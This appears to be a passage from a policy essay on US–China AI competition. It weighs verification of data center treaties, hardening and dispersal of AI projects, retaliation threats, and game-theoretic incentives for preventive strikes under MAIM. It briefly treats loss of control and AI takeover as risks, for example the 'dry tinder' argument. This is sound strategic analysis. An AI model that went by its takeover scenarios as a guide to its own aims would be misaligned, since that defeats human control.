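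The system caught one serious violation. In 1983, American satellites identified a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Soviet officials insisted that the radar tracked objects in space. The United States made further arms agreements conditional on its removal, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. The case shows that an agreement can turn a suspicious building into a clear violation. The dispute ended without an attack, but it lasted six years, which could be longer than an entire race to superintelligence.

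In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush wanted to build defenses against terrorists and smaller hostile states, but the treaty with Russia prevented this. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* mentions the possible objection that the United States repeatedly broke agreements against missile defense without fearing the consequences. This misdescribes the ABM Treaty's history, since the United States withdrew legally and the clearest violation was Soviet. It is more relevant that a threat from third countries led to the withdrawal. A ban on fortifying data centers could fail for the same reason if an owner needed protection from Iranian drones but had promised China not to build it.

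### What a data center treaty would have to define

The ABM Treaty dealt with interceptors, launchers and radars, which had few civilian uses. An agreement about data centers would have to define what is allowed within a commercial industry, and many cases would be disputed.

| Term | Fairly clear case | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| AI site | A one-gigawatt training campus | A cloud data center that rents some chips to an AI developer |
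| Hardening | Halls under 50 meters of rock | A concrete roof that stops small drones |
| Air defense | Long-range interceptors beside a remote campus | The same interceptors beside a city with several data centers |
| Dispersal | Twenty identical sites on military land | Twenty sites next to power plants with spare capacity |
| Security | Refusing all inspection | Strong protection against theft that also keeps out foreign spies |

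A treaty might allow light protection against drones and set a maximum depth for data halls above a certain amount of compute. It could also allow each country one small bunker for military computing, much as the ABM Treaty allowed missile defenses in limited areas. But exceptions would be riskier for AI than for missile defense. A hundred interceptors around Moscow made little difference when the United States had thousands of warheads, whereas about 39,000 H100 chips could perform a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The compute limit for the permitted bunker would have to be far below that number of chips, and fall as algorithms improved.

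Inspectors would also need to count the chips. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in secure data centers that both sides can audit. Controlling new chips would be the easier part, because only a few companies can design them.

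Random checks work well on chips that a state has declared. Suppose China secretly moved 70,000 chips to a scattered project, about 4% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated was inside the country, and the chips were otherwise alike. Inspectors who checked 75 randomly chosen entries on the list would have this chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.96^75 ≈ 95%

They would learn nothing about chips missing from the list, such as smuggled ones or the unreported output of a Chinese factory. The first inventory would therefore be the hardest step, and each side would suspect the other of leaving something out.

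Hendrycks and Khoja also point to location verification, one form of which times how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted computer. Signals travel through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometers away. This could reveal that a company had moved its chips to another part of the country, but states would need satellites and visits to establish whether it had put them under a mountain.

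A bolder version of the same idea would put the chips where a rival can reach them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes Plan A, under which the United States would place nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while China kept sending encrypted messages that allowed them to continue. The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China could then stop American AI without attacking American soil, so its threat to do so would be far easier to believe. Mongolia also borders Russia, which could become a problem if Russia had not joined the agreement.

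According to Forethought, the ability to destroy the chips is central to Plan A because chips that both sides hold back from AI research could become "dry tinder" and feed a very fast intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed. If that explosion would not otherwise have happened, the agreement would have made an AI takeover more likely. An ordinary promise not to bury data centers would not reduce this danger unless rivals could act within days of a breach.

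Any such agreement would also become less effective as training became cheaper. A commenter on Delaney's review calculates that if efficiency improved threefold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost about $4 million five years later. A state could then hide enough chips at a secret site, and its rival might discover the project only when training was well advanced or complete. An agreement could probably keep giant campuses exposed for some years, the period MAIM's proponents care most about, but it could not keep every dangerous project exposed.

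American and Chinese leaders have not publicly agreed to limit the burial or dispersal of data centers, or attacks on them. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, though no written statement included it. The incident channel might let one government ask the other about a suspicious construction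 site before deciding what to do.

### Protection by threatening retaliation

Even without physical hardening, a state could protect its AI projects by threatening massive retaliation against any attacker. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to this in advance, alongside hardening and secrecy. They call the strategy risky, but think it would keep a decisive American victory possible and might be no riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The commenter who defended MAIM under their essay called threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considered them a plausible but destabilizing option.

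The proponents' reply fails here because the effective way to harden is to promise retaliation for an attack, which requires no digging. A president can announce that policy in an afternoon, without a construction site for a rival to sabotage or anything for inspectors to measure. A treaty could ban such promises, but each government would know that the other might retaliate anyway.

A threat to retaliate has weaknesses that physical hardening doesn't. It is hard to believe when the attack is small, and it works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. A state that relied on retaliation would therefore still need good computer security and careful staff screening.

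A state could make its promise to retaliate more believable by placing its AI chips beside important military bases, where even a small attack would endanger forces that it would certainly defend. Delaney recommends that supporters of MAIM instead favor data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. An attack there would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. The location of data centers may also be more practical to negotiate than promises about retaliation, because outsiders could see where a government built them and an agreement could regulate where they go. But a remote data center is exposed to attack by anyone, and its owner would have to trust that a rival would strike only to stop a dangerous project.

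## Would protected AI projects make the rivalry safer?

Several researchers at RAND think the United States should protect its AI projects instead of keeping them exposed. A rival has little reason to launch an attack it expects to fail, so on this view hardening and dispersal would make the race calmer.

### Two strategies built on protection

Mazarr proposed a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium in early 2026. The United States and China would first formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the opposite of MAIM's threat. Mazarr doubts that pledges would be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. The United States would also gather better intelligence on China's progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make itself harder to hurt.

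This last element, resilience, is the core of the plan. AI companies and the government would conceal, disperse and harden parts of the AI industry, actively defend them against missiles and hackers, and build spare capacity. The rest of the country would get stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure and practice working while important systems are down.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so the main danger is a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Bombing China's data centers would do little to prevent these. Mazarr adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching and thought that applying AI mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

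Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with new ways to counter adversaries' military uses of AI. They aim to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), their measures include hardening, dispersal, redundancy, protection for key staff, a new intelligence center to watch rivals' AI programs, and a new agency to organize quick responses.

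The reviewer thinks Frelinger and Mueller's strategy relies on slow change, in which organizations take time to adopt AI and close followers can catch up, although the two mean it to work at any speed of progress. Mueller had made similar assumptions in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, expecting that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to adopt it widely. The reviewer objects that if AI began improving itself at machine speed, a country could keep its data centers intact through the transition and still fall too far behind to catch up.

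The reviewer also doubts Frelinger and Mueller's claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap. Mueller's 2025 chapter partly supports this doubt. A government has to pay most of the cost of protection in advance, and it may get little for its money if it leaves some weak points, because an attacker can target them. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist measures that make them less efficient.

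### Why hidden missiles made the Cold War safer

Nuclear strategists say a rivalry has first-strike stability when neither side would gain by attacking first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in the open, each missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying its target. If one country fires two warheads at every enemy missile, it uses 67 of its own missiles and has 33 left, while the enemy has about nine (100 × 0.3²). Both governments know this, so in a crisis either might attack just because it expects the other to.

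Now suppose each country keeps 50 of its missiles in submarines the other can't find. A surprise attack on the 50 land missiles would leave about five of them, plus all 50 at sea, and the victim could retaliate with more than 160 warheads. Attacking first no longer protects the attacker, so both governments can wait.

A secure nuclear force also protects a weak country from a strong one. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population but is quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk can beat a stronger opponent that cares less. If this is right, a country that lost the race to AGI would not be at the winner's mercy.

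This is the logic that Mazarr says MAIM inverts, because MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first.

### A data center is not a missile

When missiles are protected, a rival knows that it will suffer if it attacks, but the surviving missiles do nothing until their owner decides to fire them. An AI project that survives an attack resumes work and may go on to produce the dominance or loss of control that the attacker was trying to prevent. A rival facing a protected AI project therefore also knows that it can't stop the project, which may be dangerous even to a country that never attacks anyone.

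Mueller distinguishes preemptive attacks, which a government launches when it expects the other side to attack soon, from preventive attacks, which it launches when it expects to be in a worse position later. Secure missiles take away the preemptive motive. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but in Mueller's terms it is mostly prevention, because the attacker fears what its rival's AI will become. Protecting AI projects makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed but does not remove this fear.

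The motive to strike before being struck is weak for AI projects, even when both sides leave them exposed. A country can't save its own data centers by bombing its rival's first, because the rival still has the weapons to retaliate. When both sides' data centers are exposed, the situation is therefore less dangerous than it was with missiles, which weakens Mazarr's objection to MAIM. The motive would return if AI systems ran a country's cyberattacks, because disabling its data centers could then partly disarm it.

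The nuclear analogy works better for the rest of Mazarr's plan. Mazarr wants a country to keep so many ways of retaliating that no rival could expect to get away with an attack prepared by superintelligence. That requires nuclear forces, command systems and a working society to survive an attack, but data centers matter much less. If China made its nuclear forces harder to disable, it would have less to fear from American AI and so less reason to bomb American data centers, and no AI project would become harder to stop.

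Whether nuclear forces can stay secure is disputed. pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, exposing both to a first strike. Fearon expects states to respond with new ways of hiding or delivering their weapons, and passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Such measures take time, so they would work much better against gradual progress than against a sudden breakthrough.

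### Would secrecy cause panic?

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that a hardened and opaque race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They expect states to prefer that each can see the other's AI projects and has some leverage over them. A government that can't see its rival's project has to guess how dangerous it is, and if the project is also well protected, the government can do little about a wrong guess.

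Panic would not necessarily lead to an attack, because a large campaign required 75% certainty on the earlier figures, and secrecy makes that hard to reach. A frightened government might be more likely to speed up its own project and skip safety tests. This would increase the risk of losing control of an AI, which neither hardening nor dispersal can reduce.

Mazarr's plan has an internal conflict over secrecy. It calls for the United States to hide parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, both countries would know less about each other.

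*Analytical Evaluation Report* finds a similar conflict in the Rideout strategy. Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but they rely on intelligence agencies to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. Their position is easier to defend than the reviewer suggests, because an army has to build, test and train with a new weapon, and satellites can see much of this. This argument fails for cyberweapons, which a state can develop entirely indoors.

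Some kinds of protection, such as concrete roofs, interceptors and spare transformers, require no secrecy, so a state could combine them with inspections. Mueller warns that openness also helps a rival plan an attack. A state can't get the full benefit of being hard to hit and also reassure others by staying vulnerable. But protection conflicts most with reassurance when it involves concealment or dispersal into unmarked buildings, so a state that cared about stability could rely on other measures first.

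### Four combinations of exposure and protection

The effect of protection depends on who has it and how much each government fears the other's AI. In the earlier credibility test, the best attack on an exposed project had an 80% chance of success and cost the attacker 25. A large campaign against a protected project had a 60% chance and cost 90. V, the value of stopping the rival, depends on how fast AI advances. It might be only 20 if progress is gradual and the loser can catch up, but 100 if a sudden breakthrough could decide the rivalry, or 200 for a government that feared for its survival.

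| Attacker's expected gain | Gradual (V = 20) | Sudden (V = 100) | Sudden, with survival at stake (V = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on an exposed project | −9 | 55 | 135 |
| Large campaign against a protected project | −78 | −30 | 30 |

With gradual progress, neither kind of attack is worthwhile. The table below shows who would gain by attacking in each of the four cases.

| Case | Gradual progress | Sudden progress |
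|---|---|---|
| Both exposed | Nobody, beyond spying and minor hacking | The state that is behind, shortly before the leader's breakthrough |
| Both protected | Nobody | Nobody at V = 100; at V = 200, the state that is behind, but only with a large campaign |
| Only one protected | Nobody | The protected state, which can hit its rival's project and keep its own |
| One still building protection | Nobody | The builder's rival, before the work is finished |

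*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, both countries' AI projects are exposed to sabotage. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. As an illustration, each country might get 10 if neither sabotages and 4 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 12 and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other country does, each gets more by sabotaging (12 rather than 10, or 4 rather than 1), so both sabotage and end up with 4.

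Root finds that the prospect of AI "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports similar behavior in a board game about the AI race, where players who see their governments falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leading government from deploying radically transformative AI. MAIM's proponents would reply that a leading government that foresees such an attack may decide not to race. This reply is strongest when both projects are exposed, because the threat is then easiest to believe.

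Protecting both projects can make restraint the better choice. Suppose sabotage now always fails and each attempt lowers the saboteur's payoff from 10 to 8. Both countries then do best by leaving each other alone. This is a good argument for Resilient Equilibrium, but it assumes that a country loses nothing by letting its rival's project continue. If that project might produce a decisive weapon, restraint could be the worse choice.

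In a gradual race, neither country would attack the other over AI even if their projects were unprotected, so protection is mostly insurance against a war that begins for another reason or a terrorist attack on a data center. When progress is sudden, protection prevents an attack at V = 100, but at V = 200 the attack still happens and is larger.

Protecting a project from attack also means that no outsider can stop it if it goes wrong. If a war and an AI disaster would be equally bad, protection makes the world safer only when it reduces the chance of war by more than it increases the chance of an AI disaster. For example, cutting the risk of war from 20% to 5% would be worthwhile if the risk of an AI disaster rose from 10% to 20%, but not if it rose to 30%. Mazarr's optimism depends heavily on his belief that protection would raise the risk of an AI disaster very little.

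If only the leader's project is protected, its rival can no longer carry out a limited strike against it and has to worry about an attack on its own project. Mueller points out that a state that already had AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. The exposed state would probably hurry to protect its own project, turn to its nuclear weapons for safety, or try to steal the leader's AI.

An exposed leader facing a protected rival is in more immediate danger. The rival has the stronger motive to attack, and the leader can't easily respond by destroying the rival's AI project. The United States and China could gradually move toward this situation, because China seems to keep a smaller share of its compute in giant campuses. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the United States, which makes an attack less likely for now, but it could still use hackers or smuggled drones.

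Governments will act on how fast they think AI is advancing, which may differ from how fast it is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push states toward preventive war over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival feels insecure. The American government has limited control over such claims, since AI companies attract investment with bold predictions and have a larger voice in the debate.

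China might also have less reason to attack than MAIM's proponents assume. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. That plan would give China a reason to spy on American data centers rather than bomb them. But China would need time to catch up, so the plan makes sense only if the first country to reach AGI doesn't gain a decisive lead within months.

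### The danger while protection is unfinished

A government that is unsure about a rival's project can normally wait for better evidence. If a state starts protecting its data centers, waiting becomes more costly for its rival. Suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 200 and that the rival thinks the chance of danger is *q*. Striking the exposed data center now gives an expected gain of:

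160q − 25

If the data center will stay exposed, the rival can wait for proof and strike only if the project turns out to be dangerous. This gives 135q, which is better whenever the rival has any doubt. But if the owner will finish protecting the project before the proof arrives, waiting gives only 30q. Striking now is then better when:

160q − 25 > 30q

The rival would attack if it were more than 19% sure that the project was dangerous. If stopping the project were worth 100, the threshold would be 31%, because the rival could gain nothing by attacking later. Under these assumptions, a rival that would otherwise have waited for proof might attack on suspicion because protection is being built.

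The thresholds are higher if the owner can recover from an early strike. The owner could buy new chips and install them in the finished shelter, so the strike might only delay the danger. It would also give the owner more reason to want a shelter. If an early strike had a 40% chance of preventing the danger instead of 80%, the rival would have to be more than 50% sure when V is 200 and more than 62% sure when V is 100.

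The nuclear powers went through a similar period. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, and they stood in the open. American officials studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet force, but President Kennedy did not order one. By the end of the decade, both countries had many missiles in silos and submarines. The absence of an attack is encouraging, but an attacker in 1961 could expect nuclear retaliation from whatever weapons it missed, if only against its allies in Europe. A government would probably consider a limited strike on a data center less dangerous.

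Protection is safest to build while both governments still expect gradual progress. At V = 20, a strike isn't worthwhile even if the attacker is certain about the project. But a large shelter takes at least three years to build, so one begun at the end of 2026 would be ready around the start of 2030. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives that year if nobody delays it. If Mueller is right about AGI and its slow adoption, there is time to finish. A government that waited until a breakthrough looked two years away would have an unfinished shelter at the most dangerous moment.

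Quicker measures, such as better computer security, copies of models at other sites and modest dispersal, leave a rival less time to react, and each step is too small to justify a war. A state worried about the transition would therefore start with these measures and build underground facilities later, if at all.

If both countries built protection at the same pace, each would have something to lose by attacking the other's unfinished work. Mazarr's pledges of restraint would be most useful before either side could rely on its defenses. They would also be hardest to believe then, because each government would know how much the other could gain by breaking its promise before the work was finished.
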